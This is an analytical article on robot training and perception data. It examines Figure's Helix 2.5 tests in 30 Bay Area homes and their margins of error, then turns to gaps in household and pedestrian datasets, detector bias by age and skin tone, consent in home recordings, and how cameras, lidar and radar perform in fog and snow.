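The homes and their layouts were new to the robot, and Figure collected no data in them before the test. The robot used the sofas, beds and folding surfaces already there, which varied in height, material and friction. Figure obtained the toys, towels and bedding separately. An AI model compared them with the objects in the task-specific training data, and people reviewed the results to make sure that none matched.

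Figure had already trained Helix 2.5 on demonstrations of tidying, folding and bed-making in other places. It produced a separate policy for each job, starting all three from the same pretrained model. It kept each policy fixed across all 30 homes and did not use the test results to choose between saved versions.

Objects of the same kinds could also have appeared in the pretraining data. The check Park describes compared the test objects with the task-specific data. The pretraining collection, Index, consists of videos of people doing chores and other work, and in *Introducing Index* Figure invites people to record activities that include bed-making and laundry. Helix 2.5 had therefore probably learned from many beds and towels before its task training began.

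爱范儿 reports that none of the tested tasks made up more than 1.90% of the Index pretraining data. This shows that Index was not built around the three jobs, but the data could still include many examples of them. Figure's app was processing 30 minutes of uploaded video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. If 1.9% of one day's uploads showed bed-making, that would be about 820 hours before filtering, twice the mobile-robot data used to train π0.5.

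### What the human recordings contributed

Figure pays people to film themselves at work through a phone app. By the time it was announced, the app had been downloaded 264,000 times in 108 countries, but downloads do not show how many hours came from each country or whose homes appear. Every 1,000 hours of Index contained 373 distinct tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments, an average of about 8.6 hours per environment.

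Processing alters that mixture. Software filters the videos for quality, and people check samples for attempts to cheat the filters. Other software discards clips that look too similar to ones already accepted. Figure then rebalances the remaining clips, using quotas for tasks and groups of similar images.

Removing near-duplicates makes the collection more varied per hour but less representative of ordinary life, which is sensible if the aim is coverage. The quality filter could reduce coverage, however, if it treats dark or blurred video as poor and so removes some of the conditions a robot encounters in the evening. A count of environments would not show this, because a home filmed only at noon still counts as one.

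Park says that the policies with and without Index had the same design, training settings, task-specific data and tests, and differed only in their pretraining. The 48-point gap between them is far too large to be chance, so pretraining on Index helped.

The comparison doesn't show that videos of human behaviour are better than other pretraining data, because the weaker policy started from random weights, without the image pretraining that most robot policies now have. In the 2024 pouring experiment, an image encoder without pretraining scored close to zero despite training data from 32 environments, so the weaker policy's score of 8% in new homes is not surprising. A version of Helix that started from a standard vision-language model, as Figure's previous model Helix 02 did, would have been a stronger baseline.

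Figure also trained models on one, two, four and eight times a base amount of Index data. According to *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark), each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting the robot's next action. The first three results predicted the fourth to within 0.54% of the whole range of change.

The fit is very close, but prediction error does not reliably predict success in a home. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, a policy with an error of 0.0049 scored 0.72 on the real robot, while one with a higher error of 0.006 scored 0.90. Figure reports success rates for no Index data and for the full pretraining, which do not establish how many more successes another doubling would bring.

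An earlier paper, *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), reached a different conclusion about when human videos help. It describes robots trained on human videos and robot data, then tested on something only the videos had shown. In one case, robots had learned to put eggs in cartons, but only the videos showed how to sort them by colour. This transfer emerged as the robot pretraining became more diverse. Helix 2.5 had no robot data in its pretraining, so diverse robot data may not be essential for every kind of transfer. But the two results concern different kinds of help, because Figure supplied robot training for all three jobs, whereas the egg test required a behaviour missing from the robot data.

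### How precise the 56% is

If all 420 trials were independent, like tosses of a coin, the usual 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.564 × 0.436 / 420) = 0.047,

or about 5 percentage points. The true rate would then probably lie between 52% and 61%.

Trials in the same home are not independent, however. A low bed or a slippery table can spoil every attempt there, so a second failure in that home adds less information than a failure somewhere else. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if trials in the same home are no more alike than trials in different homes, and 1 if every trial in a home has the same result. With *m* trials in each home, the margin grows by a factor of

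√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

The 420 trials average 14 per home. If *ρ* is 0.1, the factor is √2.3, or about 1.52, which widens the margin from 4.7 to 7.2 points and the range to roughly 49% to 64%. The 420 trials then give as much information about the average home as 183 independent trials would.

The value of 0.1 is a plausible assumption. In the 2024 study, the differences between test environments imply correlations of about −0.06 to 0.15 for its four tasks. A slightly negative value means that the environments differed less than expected by chance. These estimates are rough because each comes from only eight environments with five trials in each. A humanoid walking through whole homes might also be more sensitive to its surroundings. If *ρ* were 0.3, the margin would be about 10 points.

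The number of trials in each home also affects the result. It can't have been the same for every job, because 140 does not divide evenly by 30. An uneven split would usually widen the margin a little.

Testing in more homes would have reduced the uncertainty without extra trials. With *ρ* at 0.1, seven trials in each of 60 homes would give a margin of error of 6 points, while 42 trials in each of 10 homes would give almost 11. In both training and testing, another attempt in the same room usually adds less than an attempt in a new one.

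A buyer cares about the robot's success rate in their own home more than the average across homes. With *ρ* at 0.1, the true success rate would vary between homes with a standard deviation of about 16 points, so roughly two-thirds of homes would fall between 41% and 72%, and some would fall well outside that range. 极客公园 notes that Figure's robot succeeded at least once in every home, but this is weak evidence that it works well in each one. A robot that succeeded only 20% of the time in a home would still have about a 96% chance of at least one success in 14 trials.

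These margins don't cover homes outside the Bay Area. They account for chance in which homes and trials were included in the test, assuming that the homes resemble a random sample of some larger group. At best, that group is Bay Area homes that a company could rent and bring a humanoid into. Homes elsewhere may have smaller rooms, different beds or less light, and the 420 trials can't show how well the robot would do there.

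The published totals combine all lighting conditions, so if only a few trials took place in dim rooms, the robot could have failed every one of them and still reached 56%. The article in 极客公园 recalls a common complaint that Figure's earlier demonstrations always took place in a well-lit showroom. Its writer thought the homes in the new videos still looked like 30 well-lit showrooms. That is an impression from promotional video rather than a measurement, but the totals can't be used to refute it.

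### Why the other trials failed

极客公园 reports that two robotics executives drew harsher conclusions from the result. Tony Zhao, co-founder of the rival company Sunday Robotics, pointed to the high failure rate and said that useful work requires reliability as well as the ability to handle new places. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing his own humanoid systems, said the figures prove that imitation learning does not generalise. He considers a system to generalise only if it works every time in a new place.

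Zhao's objection is hard to dispute, because a robot that fails 183 times in 420 trials still needs supervision, especially around children or fragile objects. Sunday reported that its model folded clothes successfully in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1%. Each attempt involved one garment, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them all in a basket. If each fold were independent, Sunday's rate would produce four successes in a row about 96% of the time, and Figure's 62% would correspond to about 89% per towel. Much of the gap remains after this adjustment, although a fair comparison would also need the same fabrics, homes and rules.

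The data don't fully support Ensslen's conclusion. A robot may fail in a new home because the home is unfamiliar or because the task is hard. If it drops one toy in fifteen wherever it works, it will often fail in its own laboratory too. To separate the two causes, Figure would have to run the same policies in homes that supplied their training data. Black and colleagues made this kind of comparison for π0.5.

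The closest available comparison is with Helix 02, which was trained on data collected where it would work. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's single-site success rate with half as much task-specific data. If the tasks and scoring were comparable, much of the remaining failure would seem to come from the difficulty of the tasks rather than the unfamiliar homes. But the two models also had different pretraining, so Helix 2.5 might have done even better in a familiar home. The result supports the claim that skills can transfer to new homes, but it doesn't establish how much performance drops there.

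More homes in the training data would help with failures caused by unfamiliar rooms, while better hands or more practice recovering from slips would help with the other failures. Engineers could see which problem is larger if failures were broken down by home, lighting and type of mistake.

### A general model with a map of the kitchen

Another approach uses a large vision-language model to direct a robot that can already perform a few basic movements, without training the robot on homes at all. These models have learned from pictures of many kitchens, and they can recognise a milk carton and infer that it belongs in the bin. If this works, developers might not need demonstrations from each new home.

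*HomeBody* (Gu et al., 2026) tested a Unitree G1 humanoid in homes it had never entered, using GPT Astra, a general model from OpenAI, to choose its actions. GPT Astra selects from a library of skills: walking to a place, picking something up, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking something out of it. It receives the result of each action, so it can try again or change its plan. Most systems of this kind place a trained vision-language-action model between the general model and the robot's motion controller, but HomeBody does not.

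The robot first explores the kitchen, collecting video, depth images and lidar scans from viewpoints that GPT Astra selects. GPT Astra then uses this data to build a three-dimensional replica of the room. The saved images and the replica serve as a memory for objects out of view.

The team demonstrated two jobs in one unfamiliar kitchen. In the first, the robot gathered coffee bags on the island and threw away cartons of spoiled milk and orange juice. In the second, a person asked for their medicine without saying where it was. The robot used its saved images to find the right drawer, opened it, handed over the medicine and then discarded a carton.

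No policy needed further training for the kitchen, which is good evidence that a general model can replace some home-specific training. The request for the second job did not name a location, so the robot had to connect it with something it had recorded earlier.

The system still needed data from that kitchen, but used it as a map rather than as training examples. Collecting this data takes far less work than recording demonstrations, since nobody has to steer the robot through each job. But the map can become outdated. If someone moves the medicine to another drawer, the robot will follow the saved image to the wrong place and have to search again.

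The skill library also covers only some movements. To open a drawer, the robot lines up with the handle, hooks it and walks backwards. A drawer without a handle would need a different movement, even if GPT Astra understood the request perfectly. The library also has no skill for folding a towel or spreading a duvet, and two of Figure's three jobs involved these soft materials.

Two jobs in one kitchen are also weak evidence of reliability. Even if the robot made only one attempt at each job and succeeded both times, a robot with a true success rate of just 22% would do the same about one time in twenty. One kitchen also can't show how results vary between homes. Figure's test covers only three jobs, but its 30 homes provide much stronger evidence about unfamiliar surroundings. Running HomeBody in those same homes, with the lamps off in some trials and the counters crowded in others, would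 show whether a general model's broad knowledge makes up for the missing demonstrations.

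## People, places and homes missing from the data

Figure tested Helix 2.5 only in Bay Area homes. Training data is similarly limited to the particular homes, streets and workplaces where it was recorded. A machine is likely to be less reliable around people whose bodies or surroundings are missing from the recordings.

### Where home recordings come from

HIW-500, a robot dataset released in June 2026, contains over 500 hours of recordings from 12 homes in Southeast Asia. People steered a Unitree G1 humanoid through chores such as sweeping floors, restocking a fridge and washing clothes, according to the dataset page, BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026). Cameras on the robot's head and wrists recorded colour images, and the wrist cameras also recorded infrared.

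That comes to about 42 hours per home, whereas DROID's 350 hours average 37 minutes per scene. HIW-500 can therefore show the same rooms with many arrangements of lighting and clutter, but it has few different rooms. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) describes a narrower collection, with 531.7 hours of robot recordings from four household settings, including a washing machine and a sofa.

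Twelve homes can't represent a region of several hundred million people. If one home in 20 had a particular disability adaptation, such as a lowered worktop, a random sample of 12 homes would have a 54% chance of including none. BitRobot's page gives the region but not the countries, household incomes, floor areas or adaptations. Very small homes are probably scarce in the data too, because a humanoid needs room to walk.

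Figure's *Project Go-Big* could draw on many more homes through a partnership with Brookfield, a property company that owns over 100,000 residential units worldwide. Figure trained a version of its Helix model on first-person video of people in some of these homes. The robot learned to walk to places named in spoken requests, such as the fridge, without any robot demonstrations.

The 100,000 units are the homes Brookfield owns, and Figure does not report how many it has recorded, or in which countries. Even a recording of every unit would show only one landlord's properties, leaving out informal housing, most owner-occupied houses and people who can't afford the rent. Flats in the same building tend to have the same kitchen, floor and ceiling lamps, so 100 of them may add much less variety than 100 unrelated homes. A portfolio this large probably includes some flats adapted for wheelchair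 users, but Figure does not mention recording any in its announcement.

Other collections have different limits. EPIC-Kitchens contains unscripted cooking in 45 home kitchens across four cities, according to *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on a learned simulator for robots. AgiBot World's domestic scenes are staged. Zhang (2026) reports in *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* that RoboMIND's domestic scenes come from a training base of nearly 6,000 square metres. Staging makes tasks easy to repeat, but the designers decide what counts as a normal home. Simulated homes can also be regional, as with those from the home generator Kairos-HomeWorld, whose launch Gasgoo covers in *ACE ROBOTICS Open-Sources World's Largest Whole-House 3D Dataset Dedicated to Chinese Households* (2026).

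First-person video is the easiest way to reach more places, since a person with a head-mounted camera can enter a room too cramped for a robot. Claru's catalogue entry *Egocentric Residential Video* offers 100,000 hours of chores from homes across Brazil. NVIDIA has released another 100,000 hours of human demonstrations from an internal collection of a million hours (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). To judge what such collections cover, a buyer would need the number of homes by country, income band, floor area and type of adaptation, as well as the total hours.

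### Household objects in rich and poor homes

A robot in an unfamiliar home first has to recognise what is there. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested six image-recognition systems on this task, five of them commercial cloud services. They used photographs of household items from Dollar Street, which covers 264 homes in 54 countries and records each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. They tested 117 kinds of object and accepted an answer if any of a system's top five guesses matched the label.

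Six image-recognition systems were about 10% less accurate in homes with a monthly income below $50 than in homes with more than $3,500. They were also about 15 percentage points less accurate on items photographed in Somalia or Burkina Faso than on those in the United States. All six labelled soap in a Nepalese home as food. Some objects looked different in poorer homes, while others appeared in unexpected places, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom.

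DeVries and colleagues also mapped the photographs that had location data in three popular training collections. Africa, India, China and South-East Asia had far fewer pictures than their populations would warrant. The collections' creators had searched the web mostly in English, which made the problem worse. Searches for the same thing in Hindi and English returned visibly different pictures.

Some of the measured gap may come from Dollar Street's labels. A photograph labelled "refrigerator" might show the pots a poorer family uses to keep food cool, so a system could describe the picture accurately and still get no credit. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) adds each object's function and ordinary name, so a straw mat labelled "bed" is also labelled "straw mat" and "object used for sleeping". The added labels make the test fairer, but a robot asked to make the bed would still need to know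 how to handle a mat, which it would not learn from demonstrations with duvets and raised mattresses.

Newer image classifiers still show an income gap. *STAMP* (2026) presents a method for predicting which classifiers will do well on unfamiliar data, and tests it on 1,600 Dollar Street images from homes with incomes between $210 and $1,841 a month. The classifiers that the method favoured were more accurate for every income group, but the improvement was larger for higher-income homes. The gap might be larger in homes as poor as those in the lowest group of the 2019 study, which the test left out.

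The general vision-language models that now direct some robots, such as GPT Astra in the HomeBody experiment, can do much more than these classifiers. They may do better in poor homes, but showing this would require scoring them separately for each income level.

### Which pedestrians detectors miss

Self-driving cars have to detect people of every size and appearance. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two people labelled the clearly visible pedestrians as adults or children, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers counted a pedestrian as missed if none of the detector's boxes overlapped enough with that pedestrian's labelled box.

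The table gives the average percentage of pedestrians missed, using the figures from the revised 2024 version of the paper.

| Condition | Adults | Children | Gap in points | Children's rate ÷ adults' rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 24 | 44 | 20 | 1.8 |
| Day | 19 | 41 | 22 | 2.2 |
| Night | 38 | 63 | 25 | 1.7 |
| No rain | 18 | 39 | 21 | 2.2 |
| Rain | 29 | 51 | 22 | 1.7 |

Every detector missed more children than adults. Faster RCNN missed only 5% of adults but 26% of children. The overall gap is smaller than the gap in either day or night images alone because a larger share of the adults appeared at night, when detection is harder. The published rates imply that about 26% of the adults were in night images, compared with 12% of the children.

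Li and colleagues conclude that darkness worsens the bias against children. The gap between the miss rates for children and adults did widen at night, but only by about three percentage points, and the ratio of the two rates shrank. The percentages also imply that only 71 of the study's 591 children were in night images and 20 in rain, so a change of three points could easily be chance. There is strong evidence in every condition that children are at greater risk than adults, but only weak evidence that darkness or rain widens the gap.

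Darkness had a clearer effect on the gap between women and men. The detectors missed both almost equally often by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. The night-time difference was statistically significant for six of the eight detectors.

Children are probably harder to detect partly because they take up fewer pixels. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) found that a detector tested in a driving simulator did worse on children in general, but not on children close to the car. But a car has to detect a child from farther away to brake in time.

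A shortage of children in the training data could also contribute to the gap. Li and colleagues tested whether the mix of ages affected their result by removing up to 80% of the adults from the test images, and the gap remained. But they changed only the test images, so the detectors would need to be retrained with more pictures of children to find out whether that would help.

Pathiraja and colleagues also varied the fog in the simulator. The largest difference in detection rates between body sizes fell from 9.5 percentage points in clear air to 3.2 at 75% fog, then rose to 5.0 in the densest fog. The gap narrowed mainly because detection got worse for everyone, so a smaller gap in bad weather is no reason to think that children are safer in it.

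### Why studies disagree about skin tone

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, found that detectors did worse on pedestrians with darker skin in BDD100K, a US driving dataset. Neither the time of day nor objects blocking the view explained the difference. Li and colleagues at first seemed to confirm the finding, with a King's College London press page reporting that detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians.

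The revised version of their paper does not support that figure. On average, the detectors missed 30.15% of light-skinned pedestrians and 29.71% of dark-skinned ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by two to four percentage points. At night the average gap grew to about three points, again with light-skinned people missed more often, but it was not statistically significant.

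The choice of images can change which skin tone a detector appears to handle better. Pathiraja and colleagues ran one detector on FACET, a collection of general photographs with skin-tone labels. On the full collection, it did better on people with lighter skin. When the researchers kept only photographs in which everyone pictured had the same skin tone, it did better on people with darker skin by most of their measures. The full collection also includes groups with mixed skin tones, and people in a group can differ in their distance from the camera or in how much of them is visible.

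Lighting also had inconsistent effects. When the researchers artificially darkened the full set of photographs, the detector still did best on the lightest skin and worst on the darkest. But in photographs that annotators had labelled as dimly lit, it did about equally well on lighter and darker skin, and it did better on lighter skin only in good light. Reducing every pixel's brightness is a crude imitation of night, since it leaves out headlights, glare and the noise a camera adds in the dark.

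Miss rates also depend on the minimum confidence score researchers require before they count a detector's guess. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. One detector, ALFNet, missed 7% when every guess counted and 61% when guesses needed a score of at least 0.75. Two studies could therefore report very different miss rates for the same detector and the same people.

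The most recent results suggest that skin tone matters less in some newer detectors. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found mostly small differences by gender, ethnicity and skin tone for YOLO11, a widely used general-purpose detector. But the test used general photographs, where people are often larger and better lit than pedestrians seen from a moving car.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors, including three versions of the newer YOLOv12, more often missed people who were side-on to the camera or had their legs together. People crossing in front of a car are usually side-on, so this weakness affects those most likely to be hit. Hiding a person's legs reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body, and a parked car often hides the legs of someone about to step into the road.

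All these studies tested how well software finds people in single camera images. A robotaxi may also have lidar and radar, and it can follow a person over many frames, so collision rates cannot be inferred directly from the miss rates. The miss rates do show which groups a developer should test separately.

### Wheelchairs and other mobility aids

None of these pedestrian studies reports a miss rate for wheelchair users. Li and colleagues left disability out because they considered it hard to identify consistently from a car's cameras. The major driving datasets usually label a wheelchair user simply as a pedestrian, as *PMMA* (2026) notes, so researchers can't calculate a separate rate without adding their own labels.

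One of the main mobility-aid datasets contains over 17,000 images of people using wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) notes that they all come from hospitals and other indoor settings. They therefore contain no rain, headlights or kerbs. *PMMA* introduces an outdoor dataset to address the lack of any known public dataset that shows people with a range of mobility aids and supports both detection and tracking.

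An automated taxi that carries wheelchair users might need to recognise not only that a wheelchair is present but also whether it is manual or powered. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) assembled 467 images labelled with this distinction, the lighting, the viewpoint and whether anything blocked the view. The models they tested did well on clean images but worse under strong blur. The dataset is for testing only, so it can reveal gaps in what models recognise but doesn't supply training examples.

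A household robot trained on standard worktops might recognise all the objects in a wheelchair user's kitchen but reach for them badly, because the worktops may be lower. In the fork experiment by Gao and colleagues, the robot usually failed when the table height and the fork's position were both new. Adapted homes are therefore worth recording even when their contents look ordinary.

### Privacy, consent and pay

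Collecting data from more kinds of homes puts more people's privacy at risk. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported on pictures that development versions of the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner had taken inside homes in 2020. The robot's maker, iRobot, had sent them to the data-labelling company Scale AI, and contract workers in Venezuela had posted some of them, including one of a woman on the toilet, in private social media groups.

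iRobot said that the robots belonged to paid data collectors and employees who had agreed in writing to share video with the company. Some testers later told the magazine that they had not realised other people would look at the images. Agreeing that a robot may record is different from agreeing that strangers may watch, yet much training data is useful only after somebody has labelled it. HIW-500 has over 148,000 labels for short steps within its chores. If people write or check such labels, they have to watch what happened in the home.

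A company can get clearer consent by recording its own staff on its own premises. The operators in SignIQ's *Humanoid Dual-Arm Dataset* are employees who explicitly agreed to be recorded. SignIQ also blurs the faces of anyone else who appears and checks for personal information before release. But this approach limits coverage, because each dataset comes from a single facility with a single lighting set-up.

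Figure's arrangements are harder to assess. It describes the Go-Big video as "collected passively" while people went about their activities in Brookfield homes. In the announcement, Figure does not explain how residents or visitors consented, whether anyone was paid, or how a person could have a recording deleted. A tenant might find it hard to refuse a request that came through the landlord, so it matters who asks and whether refusing has consequences.

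Figure's later Index collection pays people to film themselves through an app. They choose when to record, but a partner, child or guest who walks into view may not have agreed to be filmed. Pay also affects whose homes appear in the data, because a flat fee is worth more to a poorer household. This could bring in homes that other datasets miss, but it could also make it harder for poorer households to refuse an intrusive recording.

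Consent is difficult to withdraw once a dataset is public, because deleting the original file would not delete the copies others have made. BitRobot distributes HIW-500 through Hugging Face, where others can copy it, and RoboMIND's developers report more than 20 million downloads of their dataset.

Recording less detail reduces the harm if data leaks. The indoor mobility-aid dataset relies on depth data for this reason. Depth images show the shape of a body or room without a recognisable photograph, but they leave out colours and shadows, so a camera-based policy can't learn from them how to cope with a dim hallway.

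## Cameras, lidar and radar in fog, snow and darkness

The pedestrian studies tested only cameras, but darkness and bad weather affect a car's cameras, lidar and radar differently. Darkness mainly affects cameras. Fog and falling snow weaken camera images and lidar returns, while radar's longer waves pass through the fog and snow almost unchanged.

### How fog weakens light

Fog consists of tiny water droplets that scatter light. The share of an object's light that travels straight to a camera is

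*t* = exp(−*βd*),

where *d* is the distance to the object and *β* describes how dense the fog is. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, take visibility to be the distance at which this share falls to 5%. Because exp(−3) is about 5%, *β* is about 3 divided by the visibility.

With 50 m visibility, *β* is 0.06 per metre. An object 30 m away then sends exp(−1.8), or about 17%, of its light directly to the camera. The image does not simply get darker, however, because the droplets also scatter daylight into the lens. The brightness of each pixel is

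*I* = *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*),

where *J* is the brightness in clear air and *A* is the brightness of the fog. If a coat and the wall behind it differ by 100 units of brightness in clear air, they differ by only 17 in this fog.

A lidar pulse passes through the fog twice, on the way to the object and back, so the share that survives is exp(−2 × 1.8), or about 3%. A weak echo still gives an accurate distance if the sensor can detect it. But the droplets also reflect part of the pulse, and if their echo is stronger than the object's, the lidar records a phantom point closer to the car.

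Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) tested two lidars in a fog chamber for *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*. The lidars normally reach 100 m and 120 m, but when visibility was below 50 m, they could detect objects only up to about 25 m away.

Snow and sleet can also cover the sensors. For the K-Radar dataset, Paek, Kong and Wijaya (2022) drove a test car through the snowiest province of South Korea. Five minutes of heavy snow left a thick layer on the front camera and the lidar. Sleet froze onto the lidar, while rain ran off it. A wiper or heater might keep the sensors clear.

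### What radar gains and loses

Car radar uses waves about 4 mm long, at least a hundred times the width of a fog droplet, so the droplets scatter very little of the signal. Lidar light has a wavelength of around a thousandth of a millimetre, much closer to the size of the droplets, so they scatter it strongly. In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) left fog's effect on radar out of their simulation because they considered it negligible.

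Radar captures less detail than lidar. The radar in K-Radar has a resolution of 1°, compared with 0.18° horizontally for the lidars. At 100 m, those angles span about 1.7 m and 0.3 m, so two people walking side by side may appear as one object in the radar data. Radar also can't detect road markings or the colour of a traffic light, and many older car radars don't measure height. Paek and colleagues found that height information raised their radar detector's score from 40.1 to 47.4.

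That score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. The next table compares how well the radar detector and a similar lidar detector find ordinary cars in K-Radar.

| Weather | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 49.9 | 52.3 |
| Overcast | 56.7 | 56.0 |
| Fog | 52.8 | 42.2 |
| Rain | 42.0 | 44.5 |
| Sleet | 41.5 | 22.7 |
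| Light snow | 50.6 | 40.6 |
| Heavy snow | 44.5 | 29.7 |

Lidar did slightly better than radar in clear weather and rain, but far worse in sleet and heavy snow, probably because of build-up on its cover. The labels may exaggerate radar's advantage. Annotators normally drew boxes around cars in the lidar data, but where bad weather had erased the lidar points, they used the radar data and a dashboard camera. Cars labelled this way were likely to be ones the radar could detect.

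### Why bad weather is hard to record

Bijelic and colleagues cite an estimate that thick fog is present during 0.01% of typical driving in North America. At that rate, a car would need to drive for 10,000 hours to record one hour of it. Even in foggy regions, visibility drops below 50 m at most about 15 times a year. The team also found that extreme weather was local and changed quickly, so a crew sent to record fog may arrive after it has cleared. Fog also keeps people at home, so foggy frames tend to contain fewer vehicles and pedestrians.

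The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) notes that several popular datasets include night and rain, but fewer document fog, snow, glare or reflections from wet roads. The table describes six datasets made for difficult conditions. The first five contain real recordings, and the sixth, SHIFT, is simulated.

| Dataset | Sensors | Conditions | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog | Stereo, near-infrared and thermal cameras, two lidars, radar | Clear, light and dense fog, rain, snow; day and night | About 13,500 labelled frames, from 10,000 km of driving |
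| ACDC | One colour camera | Fog, night, rain, snow | 4,006 labelled images, each with a clear-weather match |
| CADC | Cameras, lidar | Snow | 7,000 frames |
| RADIATE | Front camera, lidar, radar | Overcast, fog, rain, snow; day and night | 44,000 frames |
| K-Radar | Four stereo cameras, two lidars, radar with height | Clear, overcast, fog, rain, sleet, snow; day and night | 35,000 frames |
| SHIFT | Several cameras, lidar | Continuously varying weather; day and night | Over 2.5 million frames |

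Training data can include two conditions without including them together. K-Radar has both fog and night, but all six of its fog recordings were made during the day. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) allowed only one difficult condition per recording when they created ACDC, so its foggy images are also all from daytime.

*Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) describes a small but more systematic dataset. It covers four routes, each driven in fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light, so a model can't infer the weather from the scenery. But it treats weather and lighting as separate conditions, so it has no category for foggy nights.

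### Recording the same scene twice

Scores from different weather conditions are hard to compare when the scenes also differ. In the Seeing Through Fog data, a camera-based detector trained only in clear weather scored 75.8 in clear weather and 78.3 in dense fog. Bijelic and colleagues explain that traffic differs between the weather conditions. For example, when traffic is sparser, fewer cars are hidden behind others.

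To avoid this problem, Sakaridis and colleagues drove each ACDC route again in clear daytime weather and matched the images by GPS position. The pairs also improve the labels. Annotators first label whatever they can recognise in the bad-weather image, then use its clear match and the original video to fill in the rest. In one snowy image, the clear view showed that an unidentifiable white area was road. Labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per image.

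The matches are imperfect because vehicles and pedestrians move between the two drives. *Boreas Road Trip* (Lisus, Leung and Barfoot, 2026) has the same limitation. It contains repeated drives of nine routes, recorded with a camera, a radar and two lidars, sometimes in different weather. Only a simulator can change the fog while keeping every car in place.

### Training in one kind of weather and testing in another

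ACDC also shows how far training in one condition helps in another. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a network to assign each pixel to a category, such as road or person. They scored it by the overlap between predicted and true areas, with 100 meaning a perfect match.

| Test images | Trained on clear daytime | Trained on fog | Trained on night | Trained on rain | Trained on snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
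| Fog | 45.7 | 68.7 | 58.5 | 65.2 | 59.2 |
| Night | 25.0 | 40.7 | 59.2 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Rain | 50.0 | 63.5 | 55.6 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 59.1 | 49.6 | 63.5 | 70.5 |

For each condition, training on images of that condition gave the best result, even with only 400 of them. The other bad-weather images also helped a good deal. Part of that benefit may be unrelated to weather, because the clear images came from another dataset, Cityscapes, which was recorded with a different camera in different cities. Networks trained on other conditions did worst at night, and even the network trained on night images scored only 59.2.

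HRNet, a stronger network, gained between 2 and 6 points in each condition when it trained on all four together, although it also had four times as many training images.

Training a model on bad weather in a separate, final stage can worsen its performance in good weather. In *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions*, Muralidhara, Schuster and Stricker (2025) trained a model on clear images and then only on ACDC, and its score on clear images fell from 61.5 to 41.6. A model trained on both sets at once scored 62.0 on clear images and 61.4 on ACDC, so the simplest protection is to keep clear images in the training data.

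### An early test of combining sensors

Sensor fusion, which combines signals from several sensors, can make detection worse, even though it should help when one sensor fails. Bijelic and colleagues showed this in an early experiment. They trained car detectors only on clear-weather recordings, then tested them in real fog, rain and snow. The table shows average precision for cars of medium detection difficulty.

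| Detector | Clear weather | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera only | 75.8 | 78.3 |
| Lidar only | 57.3 | 25.2 |
| Radar only | 8.5 | 13.6 |
| All sensors, combined at the start | 76.6 | 69.2 |
| All sensors, combined at the end | 78.0 | 68.5 |
| All sensors, exchanging information throughout | 80.3 | 77.3 |
| The same, with adaptive weights | 85.6 | 81.5 |

The two simple fusion methods beat the camera alone in clear weather but scored about 9 or 10 points lower than it in dense fog. The camera and lidar data had always agreed during training, so the detectors had never been trained on lidar data that consisted mostly of reflections from fog.

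The best method weights each sensor by how much detail it picks up. For each small patch of a sensor's image, it calculates the entropy, a measure of how varied the values are. A patch of uniform grey fog has low entropy, and the network can learn to give it less weight. The method also switches sensors off at random during training, so that the network cannot depend on any one of them.

### Removing fog or training on it

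The FogDrive dataset avoids the mismatch between scenes by using a driving simulator. It has 666 scenarios of 20 seconds each, half by day and half at night, across six simulated towns. They total 132,996 frames, or about 3.7 hours of driving, and each frame has data from four cameras, a lidar and a radar.

Panwar and colleagues generated every frame in clear air and in three densities of fog, with visibility of about 165 m, 100 m and 50 m. They added fog to the camera images with the pixel formula given earlier and weakened the lidar echoes according to the distance the light travels out and back. The traffic and labels are identical in all four versions, so any difference in score comes from the fog. The labels cover cars, vans and lorries up to 100 m away, but not pedestrians or cyclists.

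The team used this dataset to compare two ways of handling fog. The first is to remove the fog from each image with software, then run a detector trained on clear-weather images. The second is to train the detector on foggy images. The clear-weather detector scored 69.2 on clear images, and the table gives the scores on 7,188 test images at each fog density.

| Method | Light fog | Moderate fog | Dense fog |
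|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-weather detector, fog left in | 56.1 | 45.9 | 27.2 |
| Fog removed by a 2009 formula | 62.7 | 55.7 | 43.8 |
| Fog removed by a neural network | 58.5 | 50.1 | 32.7 |
| Fog removed by the same network after training on FogDrive | 60.9 | 55.9 | Below 43.8 |
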